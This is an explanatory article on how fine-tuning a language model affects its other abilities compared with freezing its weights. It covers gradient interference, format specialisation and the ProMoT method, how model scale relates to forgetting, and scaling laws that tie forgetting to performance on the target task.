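# Freezing a Language Model's Weights or Fine-Tuning Them: Performance on One Task and Ability Across Many

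## What do freezing and fine-tuning do to a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the input and computes again. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

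A developer sets a model's weights by training it, starting with a stage called pretraining. The network processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (Johnson and Hyland-Wood, 2024) classes this method as self-supervised learning, because the next token is itself the right answer and nobody has to label the text. The result is the base model. Since the text contained translations, program code, exam questions and much else, a large base model can passably do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do.

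A pretrained language model can do many tasks passably, but people often need it to do one of them, the target task, well. They can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train its weights on examples of that task. Or they can freeze the weights, leaving them as they were after pretraining, and add something around the model instead. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022) holds that fine-tuning is usually the best way to get a high score on a given task, but that it significantly lowers scores on other tasks as a side effect. The paper argues for frozen models, but the side effect is easy to derive.

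### Why training on one task can damage another

Training needs a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, called the loss. For text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6.

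Write θ for the list of all the weights, and L_B(θ) for the loss on task B, the target task. The gradient ∇L_B(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the new loss on B is approximately

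L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) − η ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

A square is never negative, so the loss on B goes down. Now take a task A that the base model could already do and that nobody is training. Its loss depends on the same θ, and the same step changes it to approximately

L_A(θ′) ≈ L_A(θ) − η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

The last term is a dot product of two different gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, training on B also improves A. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the loss on A rises. The step uses only ∇L_B, which isn't enough to determine which case holds.

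Suppose a network has two weights, the slopes for B are (2, 1), those for A are (−1, 0.5), and η is 0.1. The loss on B falls by 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. The dot product is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the loss on A rises by 0.15. It rises because the change to the first weight hurts task A more than the change to the second helps it.

Real models show much the same thing. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on the questions each had got wrong in four benchmarks. They then took the correctly answered questions whose gradients pointed against the training gradient and ranked them by the size of the conflict. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model lost 120 correct answers (36%) in the third with the largest conflict and 3 (0.9%) in the third with the smallest. The gap was much narrower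 for a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model on medical questions, where the two shares were 12.6% and 11.1%. The team also calculated how much each weight contributed to the dot product. In the Qwen model on MMLU, 49.6% of the weights moved in a direction that helped the old questions, but the harm from the rest was greater.

The formula applies to one small step, and it is of little use for a task that the base model already does as well as it can, because ∇L_A is then close to zero. But such a model is near a minimum of L_A, so changing the weights in almost any direction increases the loss. The increase grows roughly with the square of the distance from the starting weights, so a long run of fine-tuning, or one with large steps, can do damage that was not apparent after the first step.

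All of this assumes that A and B use the same weights. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, contrasted neural networks with a look-up table, where new entries don't disturb old ones. Unlike the table, a neural network can generalise to inputs it has not seen, because many inputs share its weights. This sharing also means that new training can disturb old abilities.

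Fine-tuning on a new task need not damage old abilities. One remedy is to use the gradients of earlier tasks as well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored some examples of earlier tasks and corrected any step whose dot product with the gradients on those examples was negative. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on adding numbers, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new task. When they mixed in problems of the earlier kinds, generated by the model itself, it kept all four abilities. The damage therefore comes largely from a training loss that leaves out the earlier tasks, although Marek and colleagues also find that a network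 close to the limit of what it can store must lose some of what it has learned.

### Changing the weights or building around them

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers it generates, weighting each one by a reward that measures its quality.

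The alternatives leave the weights θ unchanged. In prompting, a user writes instructions or a few worked examples into the input, and the model uses them to do the task, which is called in-context learning. A soft prompt, as used in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the input of a frozen model. An adapter is a small trained module that a developer can add to a frozen model and later remove. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an adapter that adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix.

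If θ does not change, L_A(θ) does not change either, so the base model on its own keeps its old abilities. Adding a soft prompt or an adapter changes the probabilities the combined system computes for every input, including those from task A, so its loss on A can rise just as it can after fine-tuning. Because the base model's weights are frozen, removing the addition recovers the original model exactly.

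### Retention, transfer and forgetting

Keeping a model "general" may mean either retention or transfer. Retention is keeping the base model's abilities, and transfer is improving on tasks absent from the adaptation data by training on others. Freezing gives complete retention once the added part is turned off, because the base weights have not changed, but for the same reason it gives no transfer. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) count this as a missed opportunity in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, since a small, good dataset might have improved the model on other tasks too.

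Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure a similar distinction in networks that learn tasks one after another. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of training on each and the end of training on all of them. A large negative value means the network has forgotten earlier tasks. Forward transfer is the accuracy on a task just before training on it begins, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. These measures don't fit language models well, because pretraining is not a series of separate tasks and nobody has a list of what the model learned.

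Researchers therefore choose a fixed set of other tasks and compare the average score before and after:

forgetting = (average score of the base model on the other tasks) − (average score of the adapted model on them)

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) averages over nine categories, including code, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and the refusal of harmful requests. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses three multiple-choice benchmarks. Figures from the two studies are therefore hard to compare, and a model could lose an ability that neither study tests without the loss showing up in the results. The definition also doesn't distinguish an ability that is gone from one that is only harder to elicit.

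This example uses invented percentage scores to show how the terms are related. A firm wants a model that answers accounting questions, and it also tracks the model's performance on three other tasks.

| | Accounting (target) | Trivia | Summaries | Arithmetic | Average of the other three | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 | – |
| After full fine-tuning | 80 | 39 | 30 | 66 | 45 | 15 |
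| Frozen model, module attached | 74 | 58 | 40 | 61 | 53 | 7 |
| Frozen model, module removed | 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Full fine-tuning raises the score on the target task, accounting, by 40 points and lowers the average score on the other tasks by 15. Trivia and summaries got worse, but arithmetic improved by 6 points, a case of transfer. With the module attached, the frozen model gains 34 points on accounting and loses an average of 7 on the other tasks. Without the module, it loses nothing on the other tasks, but its accounting score returns to 40. A firm that attaches the module only for accounting questions gets 74 on those and 60 on the rest, against 80 and 45 for the fine-tuned model. If the firm weighs every question equally, fine-tuning scores higher overall once more than about 71% of the questions are about accounting.

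One pair of scores per method can still be misleading, because the scores also depend on the method's settings. Suppose the firm repeats the full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and gets 78 on accounting and 57 on the rest. That is 2 points lower on accounting and 12 points higher on the rest than the first run, and most people would call it the better model. Joshi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a tool-use task under two settings. The run with the lower learning rate and fewer examples per step scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on the other abilities.

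A fair comparison of methods uses the whole learning–forgetting frontier, which is the best retention that each method achieves at each level of target-task performance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) drew such frontiers in *RL's Razor* by training dozens of models under different settings, plotting each model's performance on the new task against its performance on the old tasks, and tracing the outer edge of the points. In the invented example, the runs at (80, 45) and (78, 57) both lie on the frontier because neither beats the other on both measures. A run at (76, 50) would fall inside it because (78, 57) is better on both. Biderman and colleagues point out that a method that changes the model less will trivially forget less, so the interesting question is whether it forgets less at the same level of learning. A method will look worse than it is if its settings haven't been explored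 properly.

### From one model per task to one model for many

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve one, then the sums that involve two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials and to zero by the fifteenth, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). McCloskey and Cohen called this "catastrophic interference", but "catastrophic forgetting", which French had used in a title by 1991, became the usual term for severe forgetting.

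For a long time, it mattered little in practice if fine-tuning a language model damaged its other abilities. A team fine-tuned a pretrained network on data for one task and used the result only for that task, so a sentiment classifier was still useful if it could no longer translate. GPT-3 changed what people expected. Brown and colleagues ran one set of weights on more than two dozen datasets, including translation, question answering and three-digit arithmetic, and specified each task in the input alone. When one model is used for so many tasks, its performance on tasks other than the one it is fine-tuned for is a large part of its value.

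The accounting firm can keep both models, send accounting questions to the tuned one and everything else to the base model, and so get 80 and 60. But it then has to store a second complete model, and another for every task it adds. For the largest T5 model, Lester and colleagues count 11 billion weights in each tuned copy and 20,480 in a soft prompt five tokens long. Tuning one shared model on every task avoids the copies, but Levine and colleagues point out that adding a task later may undo the earlier tuning. The developer then has to retrain on all the tasks together, which can cost millions of dollars.

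Separate copies also require someone to know which task is coming. Wang and colleagues consider a model that faces hundreds of tasks, some of them unknown during fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues note that users now expect mathematics, tool use and work with images "all in a single model". A request to check a set of accounts and then summarise the problems for a client combines two of the firm's tasks in one reply, and neither of its two models is good at both.

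## Why does a model trained on one task fail at others?

The gradient argument shows that training on one task can raise the loss on another, but not how the model's answers get worse. Wang and colleagues studied one case closely and found that much of the damage was to the form of the answers. After training on true-or-false questions, their model answered almost everything with "True" or "False".

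### One fine-tuned model and eight other tasks

The base model was mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights, pretrained on text in many languages. The target task was Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), in which the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. Each input ends with the question "Is it true or false?", and the right answer is one word. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning, at 64 examples per step, went through them about 26 times.

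Wang and colleagues then tested the model on eight unseen tasks, with one or four worked examples in each input. Two of the tasks, like RTE, require a short verdict. In CB the model judges whether a statement is true, false or neither, and in WiC it judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The other six tasks are two sets of factual questions, translation from English into German and into Romanian, and two kinds of summary. An answer to a factual question counts only if it matches a reference answer exactly. BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE-2 (for summaries) measure word overlap with a human's version on a scale from 0 to 100.

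Fine-tuning raised accuracy on RTE from 47.65% to 92.06%. In a separate run, the team fine-tuned the same base model on English–French translation, which raised its BLEU score on that task from 1.98 to 41.80. These are the scores on the other tasks with one example in the input:

| Test task | Base model | Fine-tuned on RTE | Fine-tuned on English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (true/false/neither) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 16.07 |
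| WiC (true/false) | 49.69 | 50.00 | 50.63 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| WebQuestions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| English–German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| English–Romanian | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.59 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

After training on RTE, the model scored close to zero on every task that required something other than a judgement such as true or false. Four worked examples didn't help, and its TriviaQA score was still 0.11, compared with 19.02 for the base model. The average over the eight tasks fell only from 17.52 to 15.43, because the score on CB, a very similar task to RTE, rose by 27 points. The base model was already poor at translation and summarisation, so the factual questions are the clearest case of the model losing an ability it had.

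The model trained on translation lost 30 points on CB, a task that RTE training had improved. When the team asked it to translate an English sentence into German, it wrote a fluent French translation. When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it kept repeating the question, with "Milwaukee, Wisconsin" between the repetitions. That answer is right, but the full output doesn't count as an exact match.

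### Format specialisation

Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. They use "format" to mean whatever the sequences in a training set have in common, such as their language, length, style, punctuation and use of capitals. In RTE, the shared output format is one of two words, so the model learns to produce one of them whatever the input asks for.

To check this, they counted how often the RTE model answered "True" or "False" to trivia questions as training went on. After 300 steps it did so 90% of the time. When they gave it English sentences to translate into German, the share passed 99% after 500 steps.

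The speed of the collapse follows from the loss. For an RTE question, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

−ln P(right label) = −ln P(either label) − ln P(right label, given that the answer is one of the two)

Suppose the base model gives "True" and "False" a combined probability of 0.01, split evenly between them. The first part of the loss is 4.61 and the second is 0.69. The model can therefore remove most of the loss by learning to answer with one of the two words, before it learns anything about entailment. Every example also pushes the model towards those two words, while the pushes towards "True" on some questions and "False" on others partly cancel.

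Wang and colleagues tested the order of learning directly by randomly shuffling the RTE labels among the questions. The shuffled answers are still "True" and "False" but no longer depend on the sentences, so only the format is left to learn. The team computed the gradient on a batch with its real labels and on the same inputs with shuffled labels, then compared the two using cosine similarity. This is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, and it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

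At step 0 the similarity was about 1, so the first update would have been almost the same with random labels. After the team fine-tuned the model on the real data for 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. By then the model answered nearly all trivia questions with "True" or "False", and it still had to learn which label was correct. These measurements cover only parts of the last layer, which produces the output, and they show only that the model learns the format first. Testing whether this causes the failures on other tasks requires an intervention, which Wang and colleagues built.

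### Keeping the format out of the weights

Their method, ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), has two stages. In the first, they freeze the model and spend 5,000 steps training a soft prompt, which is 100 vectors placed in front of the input. In the second, they freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model's weights for up to 1,000 steps. Afterwards, a user attaches the soft prompt to inputs in the target task's format and leaves it off all others.

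The split of the loss explains why the order of the two stages matters. If the trained soft prompt has already raised the combined probability of the two labels to 0.99, the format part of the loss is only about 0.01 when the second stage begins. The gradient then does almost nothing to make "True" and "False" more likely overall, so the weights change mainly to improve the choice between them. Because the model's tendency to answer with a label depends on the soft prompt, removing the prompt removes most of that tendency. The worked example in the input can then once again determine what kind of answer the model gives.

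On RTE, ProMoT reached 92.78% accuracy, against 92.06% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of two questions on the 277-question development set. It scored slightly lower than fine-tuning on English–French translation (41.30 against 41.80) and higher on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice science test (81.6% against 77.2%). ProMoT therefore loses little or no performance on the target task.

The RTE model scored 17.64 on TriviaQA with the soft prompt removed, almost exactly the base model's score. Scores on some unseen tasks improved. After ProMoT training on English–French, the score for English–German rose from 3.97 to 15.52 and for English–Romanian from 1.82 to 18.54. Training on RTE raised the XSum score slightly, from 6.41 to 7.02, and Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to judge entailment made the model stick more closely to its source. In their example, the base model writes that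 Lewis Hamilton won the British Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model outputs "True", and the ProMoT model correctly names the Italian Grand Prix.

Some forgetting remained. The RTE model's English–German score halved, and the English–French model lost more than three quarters of its score on both kinds of summary.

Simpler versions of the idea don't work. The RTE model scored 0.75 on TriviaQA when the soft prompt and the model were trained together, 0.83 with a fixed soft prompt of random vectors, and 0.03 with a worked example in ordinary language before each training input. All three versions scored zero on translation and summaries. On the English–French task, using LoRA instead of the soft prompt in the first stage helped a little, with a TriviaQA score of about 5, compared with 13.63 for the soft prompt.

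Part of the RTE result has another possible explanation. The soft prompt alone, with the model frozen, already scored 91.34% on RTE, so it had learned nearly the whole task and not just its format. The second stage may have had little left to change, and smaller changes to a model cause less forgetting. This explanation fits English–French less well, because the soft prompt alone was 2.5 points behind full fine-tuning, and the new translation ability shows that the weights had learned something. The team also continued the English–French run to 20,000 steps and plotted its checkpoints. At equal English–French BLEU, the ProMoT models were better at the other tasks.

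Training on several tasks is the usual way to keep a model general, and ProMoT can be combined with it. Wang and colleagues did this with RTE and English–French translation. They trained a separate soft prompt for each task, then attached the matching prompt to every example in the second stage.

| One example in the input | Base model | ProMoT, RTE only | ProMoT, English–French only | Ordinary fine-tuning on both | ProMoT on both |
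|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 46.43 | 66.07 | 41.07 | 80.36 | 83.93 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 17.64 | 13.63 | 15.76 | 16.99 |
| English–German | 3.97 | 2.02 | 15.52 | 0.88 | 18.83 |
| XSum | 6.41 | 7.02 | 1.49 | 0.44 | 4.50 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 17.52 | 20.10 | 18.87 | 20.06 | 25.88 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on both tasks, the model scored 15.76 on TriviaQA, whereas fine-tuning on either task alone had reduced its score to nearly zero. With two formats in the training data, the model has to use the input to determine which applies, and that seems to be enough to keep it answering trivia questions. It wasn't enough for German or for summaries, and the gain in the average comes almost entirely from CB. ProMoT on both tasks kept the new translation ability and most of the model's other abilities.

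These studies date from 2022 to 2024, and all of their models have fewer than 15 billion weights. Most of the models belong to the T5 family, which reads the input with one half of the network and writes the output with the other. Most current language models use a single stack of layers for both, and Wang and colleagues tested only one such model, PaLM 8B. Fine-tuning it on English–French translation lowered its TriviaQA score from 44.69 to 37.09, a much smaller loss than mT5's, and with ProMoT the score was 42.11. Its average on the eight tasks fell 3.72 points below the base model's with ProMoT and 8.29 points below with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also do not guarantee how much of the format a soft prompt will hold.

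### The same failure in newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 fail in much the same way. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Given the input "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model returned a carbohydrate value. Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of non-food inputs as unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. When a meal was described in another language, the three models answered in that language 77.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards.

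The team also tested 16 popular models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics or coding. On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, the mathematics models' share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but their score for following the instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. Across all 19 models, scores for general abilities dropped by an average of 33.2 points. Several of those scores measure whether a model follows a required format, so the drop reflects problems with format more than lost knowledge.

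Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, better separate a loss of knowledge from a loss of the ability to follow instructions. They fine-tuned three small models on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions, then tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about form, and on MMLU, which tests knowledge. Qwen3-4B fell from 83.18 to 69.87 on IFEval but only from 70.67 to 69.94 on MMLU, and the other two models showed the same pattern. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so a model does not lose points for tending to write a paragraph instead of a letter.

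The drift builds up over many small updates that push the model in the same direction, though any single one does almost no harm. A model should answer an MMLU question with A, B, C or D, but each worked solution in the training data makes openings such as "To solve this" a little more likely and the letters a little less likely. Ren and colleagues call this erosion. To test it, they first taught a model to answer MMLU in one response format, then trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in either the same format or a different one. The model became much worse at following instructions when the formats matched, but kept most of that ability when they differed. Swapping the two formats reversed the result, and the model learned the mathematics in every case. A distinct response format seems to protect these models' other abilities as the soft prompt did for mT5.

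Two other teams report losses that depend on how the question is asked. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 versions of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek showed a deficit of 3.0 points on commonsense questions. The deficit became a gain of 1.7 points when the researchers put the same questions in a format that constrained the answer. In *CRAM* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, training on one answer format sharply lowered accuracy in the others, even though the pictures and questions were the same. The wrong answers often had the right content in the wrong form.

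The format of the training problems can also limit what a model learns. *SATQuest* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve logic problems written in mathematical notation. The model barely improved on the same kind of problem when it was told as a story or written in a standard machine-readable notation.

Fitting a format may even produce wrong answers. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study a classifier in which each answer has several equally good phrasings and the model outputs the phrasing with the highest score. Suppose the right answer is "no", both ways of saying "no" score 1.0, and both ways of saying "yes" score 0.8. Training on correct examples that always use the same phrasing for "yes" might move the two "yes" scores to 1.3 and 0.3. Their average hasn't changed, but the model now answers "yes". They prove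 that supervised fine-tuning causes such errors on an earlier task, for a limited stretch of training, if the examples favour one phrasing more strongly for one answer than for the other and the new task's inputs are off-centre. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct phrasing equally causes no such errors in their model. The proof, which they checked in simulations, covers a linear classifier, so it shows how the damage could arise in a language model but not how often it does.

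### Damage that isn't about format

Training also lowers the scores of tokens that never appear in the training data. The last layer of a language model holds a vector for each token, which sets that token's score, and every training step pushes the scores of absent tokens down slightly. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, point out that Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales up small pushes that always go the same way, so the vectors of absent tokens move as fast as the rest. They trained six models of up to 1.4 billion weights on Korean text and froze the output vectors with the smallest gradients. In five of the models, this prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on English and code, without slowing the learning of Korean.

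This effect was very small when the new data was English instructions with an ordinary vocabulary. In that case, freezing the whole output layer prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two of Han and colleagues' models and 11.6% in a third, which uses the same vectors for input and output. A dataset whose only answers are "True" and "False" leaves out nearly every word, so the effect could well add to format specialisation there, but they didn't test such a dataset.

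Ren and colleagues found a second kind of forgetting besides erosion, which they call collision. It comes from the few training tokens that produce unusually large updates because the model is confident that something else should come next. Excluding the most extreme of these tokens from training protected the models' general abilities but had almost no effect on the probability of the answer letters. Changing the format and removing the conflicting tokens therefore address separate problems.

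The timing of the decline also suggests that format specialisation is not the whole cause. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-weight Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, and the model was then tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. Its formatting errors stopped falling at checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule improved until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the original rule kept rising. Over 1,600 checkpoints, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model went from 20% to 68% accuracy under the original rule and from 20% to 13% under the changed one. The output format is the same under both rules, so the models seem to have become too specialised to the rule they trained on. Jin and colleagues regard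 format specialisation as an early and fairly shallow form of forgetting, which this slower loss follows.

Forgetting can also occur when there is no output format to copy. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attached a classifier to a language model and trained it only to give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with no text to imitate. The model's written answers began to disagree with the classifier as soon as training started. After the 11th pass through the data, the model could hardly write, and by the 13th it produced strings of unrelated word fragments. The loss did not reward readable text, so nothing prevented the updates from destroying the model's ability to write it.

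## How large is the loss, and what makes it larger?

The mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" is an extreme case, because its training set was tiny and every answer in it was a single word. Developers usually train on more varied data, and the model keeps more of its other abilities. The reported loss depends on how researchers measure it as well as on the training.

### Five tasks in a row

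In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights on five writing tasks, one after another, using only the current task's data at each stage. The models learned to simplify a text, reply to someone describing an emotional experience, write the question that a passage answers, explain how two sentences relate, and write headlines that meet a condition such as containing a given word. The team used 100,000 training examples and went through them three times.

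After each task, the team tested abilities that the training did not target. They used MMLU for knowledge, six datasets for reasoning (mostly common sense), and RACE, a set of school exam questions, for reading comprehension. Four of the nine models belonged to the BLOOMZ family, whose developers had already trained them on many instructed tasks. These are the average scores before the first task and after the fifth:

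| BLOOMZ model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion weights | 27.19 → 23.84 | 47.37 → 41.97 | 36.77 → 27.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.72 → 24.52 | 48.30 → 44.96 | 42.65 → 30.09 |
| 3 billion | 30.04 → 24.29 | 56.17 → 47.03 | 48.29 → 31.38 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.08 → 25.61 | 59.15 → 49.24 | 48.79 → 33.05 |

Every score fell, and reading fell most. Luo and colleagues express each drop as a percentage of the starting score, then average over the datasets and the five points at which they tested the model. By this measure, the largest BLOOMZ model lost 26.75% in reading, 18.37% in knowledge and 13.62% in reasoning. The average understates the final loss because it includes the early tests, when the model had lost less. By the end, the model's knowledge score was 22.6% below its starting point.

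The training did teach the models the five tasks. For example, the largest model's score on writing explanations rose from 51.47 to 68.71. But the team tried only one order of the tasks, and a different order might have given different losses.

### Do larger models forget more?

Larger models forgot more in this experiment. On knowledge, the four BLOOMZ models forgot 9.54%, 10.72%, 14.63% and 18.37%, from smallest to largest. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because larger models start with higher scores and all of them end with nearly the same score. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and all four models finished between 23.84% and 25.61%. The smallest started only about 2 points above chance, so its score could not fall far.

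RACE questions also have four options, and measuring scores relative to chance reverses the trend there. The smallest model's reading score fell from 11.8 points above chance to 2.3, so it kept about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The largest model's score fell from 23.8 points above chance to 8.1, so it kept about a third.

The starting level doesn't explain every case. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, trained three models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then on a second instruction dataset called Open-Platypus. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, stayed at chance on MMLU. Llama 2 7B fell from 40.53 to 31.13, and Llama 2 13B fell from 48.15 to 28.23, finishing below the 7B model despite starting above it. But on reasoning, the 13B model lost only 0.25 points, while the 7B model lost 2.24.

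Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found the opposite, that larger pretrained models forget less. Most of their experiments used image classifiers. They trained each model to tell apart five kinds of object, such as cats and birds, and then five others, such as dogs and ships. While learning the second set, a model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first set, whereas a model with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

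They also trained language models of 57 million to 8.6 billion weights on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. Again, the larger models had the best combined performance on the two.

One difference between the studies is what they count as the old ability. Ramasesh and colleagues mainly measured a task that the model had learned in fine-tuning just before a similar one. Luo and colleagues measured abilities from before any of the five tasks, using exam questions that look nothing like headlines or dialogue. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested what happened to the original pretraining task, which was to sort images into thousands of categories. There the losses were often severe. The table gives accuracy on that task for the smallest and largest model of two types, before and after fine-tuning on either everyday objects or photographs of house numbers:

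| Image model | Weights | Before | After everyday objects | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, smallest | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet, largest | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer, smallest | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer, largest | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

House numbers look much less like the pretraining images than everyday objects do, and training on them did far more damage. Both ResNets fell nearly to zero, and the larger one lost more points only because it had started higher. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU. The largest vision transformer never fell close to zero, and it lost fewer points than the smallest.

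Similarity between tasks also affects the size of the loss in language models. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and then on Open-Platypus, its MMLU score fell by 7.1 points in one set of runs. When the second dataset was for text simplification, which is further from Alpaca, the score fell by 17.2 points, to just below chance.

The studies also differ in how they compared models. Ramasesh and colleagues trained each model with several learning rates and plotted its learning–forgetting frontier, while Luo and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the same settings for models of different sizes. A setting that suits a small model may change a large one more than the task requires.

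Size may still give some protection. Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained models represent different classes in more separate directions, so changing the response to one class should disturb the others less. To check that pretrained models weren't forgetting less merely because they started out better, they cut short those models' training on the first task so that their accuracy matched that of models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less. These results don't guarantee that a large language model is safe to fine-tune, and a 2026 study of models with 4 to 80 billion weights found no consistent effect of size.

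### A formula for forgetting

Forgetting also depends on how well the model learns the target task. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) measured this relation by training LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B chat. The adapters had six ranks, from 8 to 256, and were trained for up to 260 steps on two datasets: OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers, and 100 news articles published after the model's training. The number of trained weights grows with rank, from about 20 million at rank 8 to 640 million at rank 256.

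He measured forgetting on Wikipedia text. At each position, he took the token that the base model predicted and computed the negative logarithm of the probability the fine-tuned model gave it. The measure is low when the two models agree. Even the base model scores above zero, because it doesn't give its own predictions a probability of 1.

Write F for forgetting and L for the loss on the target task. For OpenOrca, a straight line fits the results well:

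F = 2.0481 − 1.7334 × L

On OpenOrca, reducing the target loss by 0.1 increases forgetting by about 0.17. On the news articles, the line has a slope of −1.0615, so the same reduction increases forgetting by about 0.11. The lines account for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles.

Kalajdzievski then expressed both quantities in terms of the number of trained weights, P, and the number of training steps, N. For OpenOrca, his fitted constants give:

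L = 0.6126 + 0.0020 × [(7,000/P)^0.0424 + (72.9/N)^0.1219]^7.69

F = 0.986 − 0.00347 × [(388,000/P)^0.0351 + (23.6/N)^0.1468]^7.69

These are shifted power laws, meaning powers of P and N plus a constant. As P and N grow, the bracketed terms shrink, the target loss falls towards 0.6126 and forgetting rises towards 0.986. Each additional step adds less learning and less forgetting than the one before.

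Take an adapter of rank 8 after 200 steps. With P at 20 million, the terms in the bracket for F are 0.871 and 0.731, which add up to 1.602. Raised to the power 7.69, that is about 37.4, so F = 0.986 − 0.00347 × 37.4 = 0.86. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Rank | Steps | Target loss L | Forgetting F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 85 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
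| 256 | 200 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

A forgetting value of 0.80 corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the token that the base model predicted, and 0.91 to 40%.

Early stopping, which means ending training before the loss has finished falling, only selects a different point on the same line relating forgetting to target loss. In the table, stopping the rank-8 run at 100 steps instead of 200 reduces forgetting from 0.86 to 0.80, but the target loss is then 0.72 instead of 0.69. The larger adapter reaches 0.69 in only 85 steps, and by then it has forgotten as much as the rank-8 run has at 200.

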